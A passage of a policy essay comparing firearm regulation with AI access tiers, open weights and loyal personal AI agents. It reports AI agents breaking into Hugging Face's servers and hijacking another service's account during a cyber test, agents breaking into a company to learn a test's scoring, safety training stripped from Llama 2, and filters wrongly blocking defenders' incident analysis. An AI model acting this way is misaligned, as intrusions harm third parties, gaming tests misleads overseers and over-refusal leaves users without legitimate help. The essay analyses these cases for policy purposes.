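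This effect should be stronger with AI, because distance offers no protection. Smugglers have to carry a rifle across a border, where customs officers may stop them, but a person in Paris can download a Chinese model as easily as someone in Beijing. A country that forbids its own developers to publish weights can therefore expect only to delay the risk, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

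Researchers estimate that the lag is short. They usually measure it by counting the months between a closed model first reaching a certain test score and an open model matching it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average at about three months in October 2025. The 2026 estimates from the Singapore Consensus and the UK AI Security Institute are also in months. The lag varies by task. According to CBS News, Moonshot claims that its open model Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. But a developer can tune a model to do well on tests without making it equally good at other work.

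If these estimates are even roughly right, open models probably surpassed the models in Hong's trial by early 2026. The trial's reassuring result therefore comes from models weaker than those anyone can now download.

Measuring the effect of one country's AI rules on another would be harder than it was for gun laws. A recovered pistol has a serial number, but a fraudulent email rarely shows which model wrote it. Investigators could at least record the model when they find one on a suspect's computer, and governments could pool these records, as American police do with gun traces. There is also no obvious way to find a comparison group. Dube and her co-authors could compare towns near Texas with towns near California because the new supply of guns reached only the first group. When a developer publishes a model's weights, they reach every country on the same day, which leaves no unaffected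 country for comparison.

Hosted models offer better opportunities to study how readily misusers switch when they lose one supplier. For 20 days in summer 2026, the public could not use Fable. If other developers had shared their records, researchers could have checked whether suspicious requests to rival models rose during those weeks.

### Many small harms and a few enormous ones

All these studies rely on the fact that guns kill people often and a few at a time. The 200 counties Cook and Ludwig studied had 74 per cent of American homicides in 1990, which gave the researchers thousands of deaths a year from which to estimate an average. Even so, their estimates differed by a factor of three, and the National Research Council complained that gun deaths and injuries were too rare for many national surveys to pick up.

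The worst risks from AI would produce no such data. A pandemic caused with a model's help would appear in the records only once it happened, not beforehand as a slightly higher death rate in places with more downloads. Three years without a catastrophe prove very little, since even at a risk of 60 per cent a year, the chance of getting through them unharmed would be about one in 16. Ten years without a catastrophe would be about as likely at a risk of 25 per cent a year. Ruling out a risk of 1 per cent a year with similar confidence would take nearly 300 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

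Cook and Ludwig explain in a footnote that they left Oklahoma City out of their 1995 figures because a truck bomb killed 168 people there that year and distorted the city's homicide count. This was sensible in a study of guns, because the bombing had nothing to do with how many households own them. But omitting the single worst event from a study of AI harm could exclude most of the harm.

Forecasting with an elasticity also assumes that the next 10 per cent of holders will do about as much extra damage as the last 10 per cent did. That is reasonable for guns but not for AI models that could help people make pathogens. The millionth holder of such a model might add no harm, and the next might cause more deaths than all the others together. The firearm studies can therefore help with more common harms from AI, such as fraud, harassment and most cyberattacks. Their estimates can't be scaled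 up to forecast a catastrophe, and the small effect of one more gun is not a reason to dismiss that risk.

Nuclear engineers also have few disasters to study, so they estimate how often each pump or valve fails and work out which combinations would cause a meltdown. Researchers could study AI-assisted attacks in a similar way, by measuring how often novices complete each laboratory step, how often DNA suppliers fill a suspicious test order, and how often a developer's filters miss a dangerous request. Errors in the separate figures multiply, so the total might be wrong by a factor of 100 or more, but researchers would still learn which step was easiest to block. They would also miss any route to disaster that nobody had thought of. For example, a list drawn up before July 2026 might well have omitted AI agents that break into another company to find out how a test is scored.

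## Weapons licensing as a model for tiered AI access

Most countries make more dangerous guns harder to obtain and bar some people from having any. AI companies have begun to do something similar through tiered access, giving more dangerous capabilities only to users who pass stricter checks. Gun law offers nine decades of experience with tiers, including one that largely collapsed in October 2026.

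### American and British gun tiers

The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers the lowest tier, which includes most American guns. Anyone who sells guns as a business needs a federal licence, and some people, such as convicted felons, may not have a gun. Since the 1990s, licensed dealers have also had to run a background check on buyers, which usually takes a few minutes.

The National Firearms Act of 1934 created a stricter tier for machine guns, silencers, and short-barreled rifles and shotguns, now defined as those with barrels under 16 and 18 inches respectively. The act also covers "destructive devices" such as grenades. The government must keep a central registry of all these weapons (Federal Register, 2026). Buyers needed official approval and paid a tax of 200 dollars, almost 5,000 in today's money. ATF, the federal agency that enforces gun laws, says Congress wanted to curtail or even stop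 the trade in these weapons because gangsters used them. But Congress never raised the tax, so inflation made it less and less of an obstacle.

Machine guns have had their own tier since 1986, when Congress barred civilians from acquiring any not already lawfully owned that May. Roughly 175,000 older ones remain legal to trade, and they typically cost tens of thousands of dollars because the supply cannot grow.

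In 2025 Congress cut the tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled guns and a group of unusual concealable weapons. Gun-rights groups and several states sued, and in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Congress's power to tax, on which the registration rules had rested, no longer supported them. *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (Diaz, 2026), published by NPR, reports that the ruling protected only the plaintiffs. But the Justice Department chose not to appeal, and on 9 October ATF stopped requiring approval or registration for these weapons anywhere in the country. National Law Review's *ATF Stops Requiring Certain NFA Approvals and Registrations* notes that dealers must still run background checks. *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA “Liberty and Justice For All”* (Lickenbrock, 2026), published on a website run by the campaign group Everytown,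 objects that private sellers need not run them except in states that require it.

The tier for silencers ended because Congress had based it on a tax and then removed the tax, not because silencers had become safer. American access tiers for AI have even less legal support, since they depend mostly on company policy and on government orders about particular models.

In Great Britain, by contrast, nobody may have a rifle without a police certificate, and the applicant must show a good reason for each gun, such as membership of a target-shooting club or permission to shoot deer on somebody's land. Police do not normally accept self-defence as a reason. They check the applicant's criminal record, medical history and gun cabinet, and they can attach conditions on where the holder may shoot. The certificate lists each gun and expires after five years.

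These checks depend on the people who make them. In 1996 Thomas Hamilton used handguns he owned legally to kill 16 children and their teacher at a school in Dunblane. A detective had urged his superiors in 1991 to consider withdrawing Hamilton's firearms certificate, but they let him keep it. Parliament then banned nearly all private handguns, deciding in effect that it could not rely on vetting the owners.

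| Rule for guns | What it attaches to | Nearest AI practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 weapon classes and the 1986 freeze | The object | OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings for models |
| Ban on felons having guns | The holder | Anthropic's choice of organisations that may use Mythos |
| Dealer licences and background checks | The sale | A developer's decision to open or refuse an account |
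| British "good reason" | The intended use | Filters that judge each request to Fable |
| Laws against assault and murder | The actual use | Laws against hacking, whichever tool the hacker used |

### Fable, Mythos and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected government and technology partners, including companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to customers worldwide. Fable and the new Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, which Anthropic split into two tiers by giving Fable guardrails that blocked some questions about cybersecurity and biology.

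Anthropic gives its reasons in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). The company wrote that Mythos without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic made that judgement itself and stood to profit from the release.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what changed when Fable came back on 1 July after the government's export-control order. Anthropic blocked more cybersecurity requests and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, less capable model. Some users soon complained that Fable was refusing basic biology questions and restricting ordinary programming. Anthropic admitted that some routine coding tasks would go to the older model, and promised to get better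 at telling misuse from legitimate requests.

OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in much the same way, giving only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. Both companies rate their models, vet the users and filter what those users can do, and they can change any of these after the sale.

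### Two academic designs

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argue that developers should open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could still have open weights. If a more capable model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it, much as researchers must apply for genetic data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, without receiving its weights. Some models might be too dangerous to release at all.

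Letting approved researchers download a model has gone badly before. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan. UK Biobank can cut off a researcher who breaks its rules, but cutting off a researcher would not undo the leak of a model. The sandbox is therefore much safer, though it gives researchers less freedom to examine a model's internals.

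Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, classify who may use a system rather than how its developer releases it. They propose three tiers:

- *AI for Learning* has deliberately limited capability. Anyone may use it anonymously, and open weights are appropriate.
- *AI for Exploration* serves researchers, programmers and businesses. Registration, identity checks and monitoring become stricter as capability rises.
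- *Full-Scale Frontier AI* is for vetted organisations, with every use recorded. The weights stay private, and the provider can revoke access.

A regulator would score each system from 1 to 3 for its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of errors or misuse in its field (D), and its declared purpose and safety record (S). The highest score decides the tier:

tier = max(C, A, D, S)

A programming agent that scores 2 for capability could still score 3 for autonomy if it works for days with authority to act on outside systems. That 3 would put it in the frontier tier even if all its other scores were 2. This rule stops a developer from offsetting one serious danger with low scores elsewhere, but it could also put a mediocre agent that pays a company's invoices overnight in the same tier as Mythos.

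Autonomy also depends on what people connect to a model. Anyone who downloads a learning model could build it into an agent, and nobody would score it again. Toh and Jain accept this risk in the lowest tier because they think a weak model can do only limited damage. That is reasonable for one copy, but less so when someone runs thousands.

Both designs leave the exact thresholds to others. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop them with specialists in fields such as biosecurity, while Toh and Jain want independent evaluators to certify each system's tier. They also want a ceiling above which nobody may build a system.

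### Measuring a capability before release

An ATF inspector can measure a barrel with a ruler, yet even the rule on barrel length has caused long disputes. In 2023 ATF reclassified many pistols with an arm brace as short-barrelled rifles, which affected millions of guns. A federal court threw out the reclassification the next year.

The amount of computing used to train an AI model is the closest equivalent to barrel length. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate this number in advance, but Toh and Jain warn that it becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. They would use it only to set a minimum tier, and would give more weight to tests of whether the model helps with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

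Such tests apply to the version the developer had in the laboratory. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for under 200 dollars. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that European duties for people who modify a model apply only to substantial changes, and removing refusals takes too little computing to count as one. Similarly, a part the size of a thumbnail can turn a common pistol into a machine gun, so American law treats the part itself as a machine gun. But the examples used to remove a model's refusals may be ordinary text, and a new set takes minutes to write.

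A regulator would therefore need to test open and hosted models differently. If a developer plans to publish the weights, the tier should depend on what the model can do after a determined team has removed its safeguards. If the developer will host the model, the regulator also needs to know how well the safeguards resist attack. That is hard to predict. For example, the government suspended Fable three days after its release because Amazon researchers had used it to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic objected that other models could find the same flaw, so a fair test would also have to compare each model with what attackers can already use.

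### Counting copies

The 1986 freeze worked on lawful machine guns because each one is a separate object with a registered owner. A similar freeze on model weights would achieve very little, since anyone with a copy could make more. A government could freeze the capability of newly published models, but not the number of copies of existing ones.

Cheap copying has weakened even the top tier, which covers machine guns. People now use 3D printers to make parts that convert semi-automatic guns into machine guns. ATF recovered 5,454 conversion parts between 2017 and 2021, nearly seven times as many as in the previous five years.

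A registry could still record kinds of model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser et al., 2024) proposes that developers register each frontier model before deployment and report its size, training data, test results and security measures. They would update the entry twice a year, and other companies could use only registered models. Developers would not need a licence, but those who failed to register would be fined a share of their annual turnover. This is closer to approving a type of aircraft than to registering a gun, because a government would know which models exist and who made them, but not who has a copy.

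The provider of a hosted model can count accounts and see how much each one uses the model. Usage per account matters more than the number of copies, because one customer running a thousand agents may be a bigger concern than a thousand customers asking a few questions each.

### Seeing a user's purpose

An American gun dealer has to ask whether the buyer has a criminal record, but not what the gun is for. British police do ask what it is for, and can check with the owner of the land where the applicant plans to shoot. Neither sees what the buyer does with the gun afterwards. A company that hosts a model can read every request, so it has far more evidence of what its users are trying to do than any gun dealer has about a buyer.

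But a request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. Suppose one cybersecurity request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99 per cent of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are malicious, and the filter stops 99 of them. It also blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests, so only about one blocked request in a hundred is malicious. These figures are invented, but they show how even an excellent filter could produce complaints like those about Fable.

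Vetting the holder reduces this problem. Once a company has confirmed that a customer runs a hospital's network, it can let the customer test that network without interruptions from a filter. The company would still need to watch for stolen accounts and for tests on other people's networks. It could also limit testing to network addresses the hospital has proved it owns, much as British police can limit a rifle to a named shooting range. This works less well in biology, where a vaccine researcher and a would-be killer may need the same explanation and can ask for it without giving an address the company could check.

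### A head start of two to five months

A sawn-off shotgun is as dangerous now as it was in 1934, so lawmakers can leave it in the same tier for decades. But a tier that restricts access to an AI model loses its effect once people can download an unrestricted model with the same capabilities.

Suppose open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, consistent with estimates that the lag is a few months. If vetting takes two months, defenders get two to five months of exclusive use, and at the shorter lag, vetting takes up half the time.

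| Open models trail by | Vetting takes 2 months | Vetting takes 4 months | Defenders already vetted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months of exclusive use | None | 4 months |
| 7 months | 5 months | 3 months | 7 months |

Whether this head start is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can use it. If a hospital needs three months to find a flaw and install the fix, a two-month head start leaves it exposed for a month, while a five-month one leaves two months to spare. The easiest improvement is to vet organisations before the next model arrives and let the approval last several years, as a British gun certificate does. Defenders would then have the full head start with each new model.

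The calculation assumes that only vetted defenders have the capability in the meantime. A stolen login or leaked weights would end their head start early, and a foreign government might develop an equally good model.

Once an open model has caught up, blocking the same requests on a hosted model mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules. Each cyber tier should therefore have a review date. In the 1990s, American officials similarly had to keep raising the speed at which export controls applied to computers as ordinary machines became faster. Biology is different because, as the Covid vaccines showed, a few months' warning does not give defenders enough time. For knowledge that could help start a pandemic, a tier that lasts five months would only postpone the danger, so removing that knowledge before release matters much more.

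### Incumbents and trusted users

Critics fear that tiers protect companies and institutions that are already powerful. The 1986 freeze favoured people who already owned machine guns, since the price of their guns rose. DeepLearning.AI warns that government review of AI releases could lead to regulatory capture, with only a few developers' models being approved. Large organisations are also more likely to know whom to ask for early access, though a small hospital may need it more.

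Some of this is avoidable. A regulator can set the frontier threshold high enough that only very expensive models reach it, so that testing adds little to their cost. It can also reserve early access for small organisations that run essential services. Toh and Jain rely on a broad middle tier and on access for vetted researchers, though they acknowledge that restricting frontier models will still concentrate capability in fewer hands. None of these measures helps a company whose business is publishing the most capable weights it can make, because the top tier forbids that. Only a serious danger from publication could justify the harm to such a company.

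Developers can also use safety restrictions to hold back competitors. Anthropic made Fable give worse answers about how to build powerful AI models. It may have had a safety reason, but the restriction also handicapped customers who wanted to compete with Anthropic. An outside body should have to approve such restrictions.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that restrictions push people towards unmonitored tools. It cites a 2025 survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected, or had evidence, that staff were using AI tools their employers had banned. This shows that people evade inconvenient rules, but a frontier tier is not meant to stop office workers who want help with a report. The paper's preferred approach is open weights with safeguards built into the computing hardware, but it also predicts that pairing restrictions with subsidised access to monitored cloud services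 would keep more activity where auditors can see it. That is a point in favour of tiers that offer such access.

Officials who decide whom to trust may also abuse that power. Alabama authorities denied Martin Luther King a permit to carry a concealed gun after his house was bombed in 1956. New York could refuse a carry permit to anyone who could not show a special need for one until 2022, when the Supreme Court struck down the rule in *Bruen*, partly because it left so much to officials' judgement. An administration that had called an AI company a national security risk for refusing the government's terms might likewise find reasons to deny access to a newspaper or a civil liberties group.

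The usual reply to concerns about officials' discretion over licenses is to remove that discretion. American law gives ATF 60 days to decide on a gun dealer's application, and the agency must grant it if the applicant meets the listed conditions. An AI regulator could similarly publish its conditions, give reasons for each refusal and let applicants appeal to a court. Leaving the choice to developers would create the same problem. Anthropic, for example, picked the first Mythos partners and had no legal duty to explain why it left anyone out.

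Fixed conditions are also easier to cheat. A front company can arrange a clean criminal record and a registered address, but an experienced official might notice that it has no real business. A regulator could let officials refuse applicants on suspicion, but only with evidence that a judge can review. This would still wrongly exclude some people, who would need a way to challenge the decision quickly, before the head start ended.

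### Licensing laboratories

American rules on dangerous pathogens control the materials and the people who handle them, but leave most knowledge unrestricted. The Federal Select Agent Program keeps a list of regulated organisms and toxins. McKernon and colleagues describe how laboratories that hold them must register, report who has access, and explain their safety and security measures. The government inspects the laboratories and runs background checks on key people. Nobody needs a licence to read a textbook about anthrax or teach microbiology.

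Governments have found it hard to restrict the knowledge itself. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. The next year the board reversed its advice on most of the work, and the journals published both papers in full. Licensing laboratories was still useful, because anyone repeating the experiments also needed the virus, equipment and skill.

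AI weakens this arrangement by supplying some of the skill. Unlike a published paper, a model can answer a novice's questions at each step. But it cannot supply the virus or the equipment, so governments can still rely mostly on existing controls over laboratories and companies that sell DNA, though they would need to tighten these as models improve. A restricted tier of AI access would then only have to cover the most dangerous biological help, and students could still ask how viruses work.

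Computer security has no equivalent of the laboratory. An attacker already has a computer and an internet connection, and a model that can explain an intrusion can often carry it out. The closest thing a government could license is a data centre that holds frontier weights. The government could require much the same information that it requires from a laboratory with anthrax, including who has access to the dangerous material and how the site prevents theft. It could also require background checks on staff, though these may well miss a dangerous insider. The scientist the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters worked with anthrax lawfully.

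## Self-defence and personal AI loyal to its user

Most people who buy a gun for protection are worried about criminals rather than governments, and the same worry may give them a claim to capable AI. Fraudsters clone voices, companies can use agents to work out what each customer will pay, and hostile agents break into computers faster than an unaided person can respond. A claim to AI for protection against these things is narrower than a claim to AI in general. Unlike guns, protective AI also raises the question of whom it works for.

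### Huemer's accomplice and McMahan's prison

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2003), in *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, argues in three steps:

1. The right of self-defence is very important.
2. A ban on guns would seriously violate it.
3. A ban on guns would therefore be a serious violation of people's rights.

To support the second step, Huemer imagines a killer who breaks into a house while an accomplice holds the victim down. The accomplice injures nobody, but most people would think him nearly as bad as a murderer. Huemer thinks the accomplice would be just as bad if, instead of holding the victim down, he ran off with the gun the victim kept by the bed. He compares this to a government confiscating guns, because some of the people it disarms will be killed or robbed as a result. He doesn't think it matters that the government acts long before any attack, or that it cannot know who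 the victims will be. Leaving people with less effective means of defence would make confiscation less wrong, in his view, but still very wrong.

Huemer thinks the right to own a gun can be overridden if private guns do many times more harm than good. He believed that they did more good than harm, though later research on concealed handguns points the other way. Even his demanding standard would allow some limits on AI. In the hypothetical example of a model that helps people make a pathogen, expected deaths were 2,000 times the lives saved.

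Jeff McMahan, another philosopher, took the opposite view in a New York Times essay excerpted in Turtle Talk's *Why Gun 'Control' Is Not Enough* (2012). He argued that when most citizens are armed, criminals get better weapons and become readier to use them. People who buy guns may be safer, but everyone else is more vulnerable. He concluded that the United States should ban private guns entirely or almost entirely. Samir Chopra (2012), in *Liberal Democracies and Armed Insurrections*, rejected the ban but shared McMahan's doubts about the political benefits of gun ownership.

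In a later post, *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, McMahan gives the example of prisons. Prisoners are in danger from one another, and guards cannot be everywhere, yet it is hard to believe that prisoners would be safer with guns and no guards. McMahan thinks the right of self-defence derives from a more basic right to physical security, so disarming people does not violate it if they end up more secure. He says a better comparison than Huemer's kind of example would be someone who disarms both the attacker and the victim, and then protects the victim.

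Huemer answers in *Gun Rights as Deontic Constraints* that a ban would not make everybody safer. He describes a woman whose violent former husband outweighs her by 70 pounds and whom the police will not guard. If neither of them can buy a gun, she is at his mercy. The example is a good reply to the claim that a ban wrongs nobody, but a less convincing reason to reject a ban that would save many more people than it endangered. Huemer replies that a government must avoid violating rights itself before it tries to stop others from violating them.

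### The same argument for AI

Huemer's argument can be rewritten for AI as follows:

1. People have a right to protect themselves against fraud, manipulation, spying and intrusion.
2. When attackers use AI, people often need AI to protect themselves effectively.
3. A government that keeps protective AI from them therefore wrongs them, unless access would do many times more harm than good.

The right in the argument's first step is usually weaker than a right to defend one's life, because most of these attacks threaten money or privacy. But the second step is stronger for AI than for guns, because McMahan's solution depends on disarming the attacker too, and no government can take a downloaded model away from a fraudster in another country.

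McMahan's concern about people without guns also applies to personal AI. If half the households in a street have software that screens calls, thieves will ring the other half. The right Huemer defends would stop a government from taking the software away but would not oblige it to provide any. McMahan points out that supporters of gun rights do not usually say the state must hand out guns. Handing out call filters would be much safer, because nobody can use one to rob a neighbour. The self-defence argument therefore supports a right to be protected by AI more strongly than it supports a right to a model that will do anything.

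The accomplice in Huemer's example takes away something the victim already has, whereas a company that refuses to let people use its own model for a particular job is more like a locksmith who turns down work. On this reasoning, a government that banned an open-weight model would be more blameworthy than a developer whose hosted model refused a request. The difference matters less to a customer who depends on the developer and discovers the refusal during an attack.

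### When safeguards blocked the defenders

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse. It wanted AI to reconstruct what the intruder had done, list the passwords and keys it had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. When staff submitted the log to hosted frontier models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code. CBS News names Claude Opus and Fable among these models.

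Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days and that no attack data or stolen credentials left its systems.

People drew different lessons from this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business is built on open models, told Fortune that they let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission", as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Sacks's rule would be dangerous if applied generally, because one foreign developer could make any American safeguard pointless by leaving it out, including those on pathogens. Hugging Face's own disclosure is more careful, advising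 defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware but adding that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The attackers had fewer restrictions than the defenders. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced its models' refusals for the cyber test that led to the intrusion. It later admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security teams. Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2 for the analysis if the companies whose models it tried first had given it similar access in June, but it would still have had to send them its data.

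Hugging Face also had engineers and computers that most victims lack. A reader of the disclosure asked whether smaller organisations could analyse such an attack with a model that fits on their machines. Another replied that four small AI computers could run GLM-5.2. Even if that is right, few households will buy four, so most people will need somebody else to run their protective AI.

### Four requests

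The law generally allows force in self-defence only when an attack is under way or about to happen (imminence), nothing less harmful would stop it (necessity), and the response is not out of scale with the threat (proportionality). These limits apply to using force, so people may have a protective AI agent before anyone attacks them, just as they may fit a lock before any burglar comes. But the limits are a useful test of what the agent may do to others.

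| Request | Imminence | Necessity | Proportionality | A loyal agent should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a scam call | The caller is on the line | The victim may not spot the fraud | The caller loses only a call | Do it |
| Negotiate with a company's agent | There is no attack | Does not apply | Does not apply | Do it, without lying |
| Trace an intruder | The attack may be over | The victim needs to know what happened | Harmless within the victim's own records | Do it, without entering other people's computers |
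| Disable the intruder's machine | Sometimes met | Seldom met | Hard to judge, because the machine may belong to a bystander | Refuse, and ask the machine's host or the police to act |

Blocking scams is the easiest case, but the agent may sometimes block a genuine call from the user's bank or daughter, so it should let the user see what it has blocked.

A company that bargains hard isn't attacking anyone, so its customer can't use self-defence to justify conduct that would otherwise be wrong. Her AI agent can keep quiet about the most she would pay, but it should not invent a rival offer. American lawyers follow a similar rule when they negotiate.

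Hugging Face traced its intruder by reading its own logs. If it had followed the trail into somebody else's server without permission, it would have done what the intruder did. Tracing is also risky because an AI agent usually has only its user's word that he is the victim. A violent man might say that the woman hiding from him has hacked his account, and ask where she is. His agent could help him prepare a report for the police without giving him her address.

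Hugging Face would have been wrong to hit back. OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an account on another service and used it to relay their traffic, so an attack on that relay could have hurt the account's owner. It would also have achieved little, because the agents worked through many short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face removed them by closing the hole, rebuilding the affected machines and changing the stolen credentials.

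American computer-crime law has no general exception for victims who break into an attacker's machine, and bills in Congress to create one have failed. Agents that struck back automatically would also be easy to exploit, because a criminal could route an attack through a hospital's computers and cause thousands of loyal agents to retaliate against the hospital.

### Gun, bodyguard and lawyer

A gun works for whoever holds it, including a burglar who takes it from its owner. An AI agent that worked the same way would empty its user's bank account for a thief who had stolen her phone. A bodyguard, by contrast, knows whom he is protecting and can refuse if his client tells him to beat up a photographer.

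A lawyer is a better model for much of what people will want from an agent, such as reading contracts, negotiating and keeping secrets. American lawyers must avoid conflicts of interest or get the client's informed consent. They may not help a client commit a crime or a fraud, but they may explain the law and help her challenge it in court. They must keep her confidences, with a few exceptions, such as when disclosure could prevent a death. The client gets loyalty without unconditional obedience, and she can trust her lawyer partly because other people's lawyers work under the same limits.

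An agent's duty to its user's interests can also conflict with her instructions. Suppose she tells it to send her savings to a man she met online, and it recognises him as a fraudster. If the agent obeys, it fails to protect her, but if it overrules her, it becomes something like the AI parent that Barak objects to in *All Watched Over*, which controls people for their own good. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to warn her clearly, wait a day if she had agreed to such delays in advance, and then do as she says.

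### Agent advocates and fiduciary assistants

Most people's agents may not be loyal to them. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect that the companies that dominate search, shopping and social media, or rivals hoping to replace them, will control the first successful agents, which they call "platform agents". A platform agent would know its user as well as a close friend does and could use that knowledge to manipulate her, for example by steering her towards products whose sellers had paid the company. A traveller can now arrange a second stay directly with an Airbnb host to avoid the platform's commission, but she may lose that chance if a platform agent makes her bookings. She would also find it hard to switch agents after hers had spent years learning her habits.

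Kapoor and colleagues instead propose "agent advocates", which would represent only the user and run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. An advocate could read social media for her and pass on what she wanted without exposing her to tracking. It could also search for better deals and help users act together against a platform. Governments would have to stop platforms from blocking such agents, make it easy to move personal data, and provide affordable computing power and public AI models.

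The plan includes ways to make the agents trustworthy. An agent would carry credentials that identify who is responsible for it and perhaps certify that it owes a duty to its user. Clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion, and a user could tell her agent to deal only with agents as capable as itself. This last protection would help a shopper who can choose between sellers more than a tenant with only one landlord.

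Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that advocates might embolden criminals. They still claim that advocates, with proper safety rules, would be a Pareto improvement on platform agents, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. This claim is too strong, because platforms would lose money, and a person might be worse off if their attacker had an advocate that no company was supervising.

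A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to put another person's interests first. In 2020 the physicist Anthony Aguirre and three colleagues applied a similar idea to AI assistants. They argued that people should be able to expect loyalty from an assistant, as they do from a doctor or lawyer. In their view, an assistant should give priority to its user and should minimise and disclose conflicts of interest.

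In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) supports "Tool AI" that empowers people and that they can control, but he would prevent anyone from building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. This limit could conflict with the self-defence argument, because if attackers had such a system, their victims might need something similar to resist it. The limit therefore protects people only if governments can enforce it on attackers too.

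*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots already meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties. The duty could fall on the companies that develop and provide the AI, or on the AI system itself. Putting it on the company is simpler because a company has money to pay damages. Some participants wanted the AI to owe duties to many parties, perhaps including the general public. That might prevent harm to outsiders, but an assistant that had to balance its user's interests against everyone else's would no longer be loyal in the way a lawyer is.

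### If the law is bad

"Law-Following AI", by O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI agents should refuse illegal orders. It would apply legal duties to the agents themselves without giving them the full rights of legal persons. Earlier proposals relied on programmers translating a few rules into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues think agents will be able to read the laws themselves, keep up with changes and consult human lawyers in hard cases.

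The workshop report gives several reasons for using law rather than a developer's moral principles. Elected legislatures have a better claim to set limits than companies do, laws are written down and usually more precise, and courts can settle disagreements about what they mean.

The drawback is that a bad law would bind every agent at once. In 1850 the US Congress strengthened the penalties for helping enslaved people escape. Many people broke that law, and we now admire them for it. If they had depended on law-following agents to send messages and arrange transport, every agent would have refused. They could still have acted without AI, but acting without it becomes harder as people rely on agents for more of what they do.

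Even good laws may work badly if nobody can break them. The workshop report observes that people resent perfect enforcement of rules they approve of, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could also mean strictly applying rules that legislators never expected to be applied that way. The report concludes that AI agents should probably not obey every law perfectly.

O'Keefe's earlier online version, *Law-Following AI 1*, answers part of the objection by requiring agents to follow a defined set of laws rather than all of them. A commenter asked whether it would be better to train AI directly on what people want. But people want different things, so the developer would end up choosing between their preferences.

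The set of laws an AI agent must follow could be different for governments and private citizens. An official's agent should follow a broad set, because it acts with the state's power and the courts often cannot hold officials liable for abuses. A citizen's agent could have a shorter list of things it must refuse to help with, such as violence, theft, fraud and breaking into computers. If its user might be breaking some other law, the agent could warn her and help her challenge that law. A legislature would still have to write the list, and a dictatorship could add criticism of the government to it.

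### Open weights or duties on developers

Kapoor and colleagues consider open weights "likely essential" for agent advocates, partly because the developer of a hosted model might cut off a firm that had built an advocate on it. They also say open weights give users a real guarantee that an agent is acting only for them, which is only partly true. Someone who runs a model on her own computer can prevent it from reporting to its developer, and nobody can change it overnight. But she cannot tell by inspecting its billions of weights whether the developer trained a hidden loyalty into it.

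The law could secure much of the same loyalty from hosted models. It could forbid providers to take undisclosed payments for recommending products, require notice before major changes, and let users take their records elsewhere. It could also require a provider that blocks an urgent defensive request to give a reason and have a person review the decision within an hour. Speed matters because damages awarded a year later would not have helped Hugging Face find the stolen credentials.

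These duties depend on a government willing to enforce them, so they are weakest when the user needs protection from that government. That government could order a provider to hand over the user's conversations, which lack the general legal protection of a client's talks with a lawyer. In a dictatorship, an open-weight model on a private computer may be the only loyal AI a dissident can get.

Most people in a democracy could rely on an independent company that runs an open-weight model for its customers and owes them a lawyer's duty of loyalty. They would not need their own hardware, and no platform could stop the service by withdrawing the model. Kapoor and colleagues similarly expect few users to build their own agents. This arrangement would require developers to publish models good enough for personal protection, but not every frontier model.

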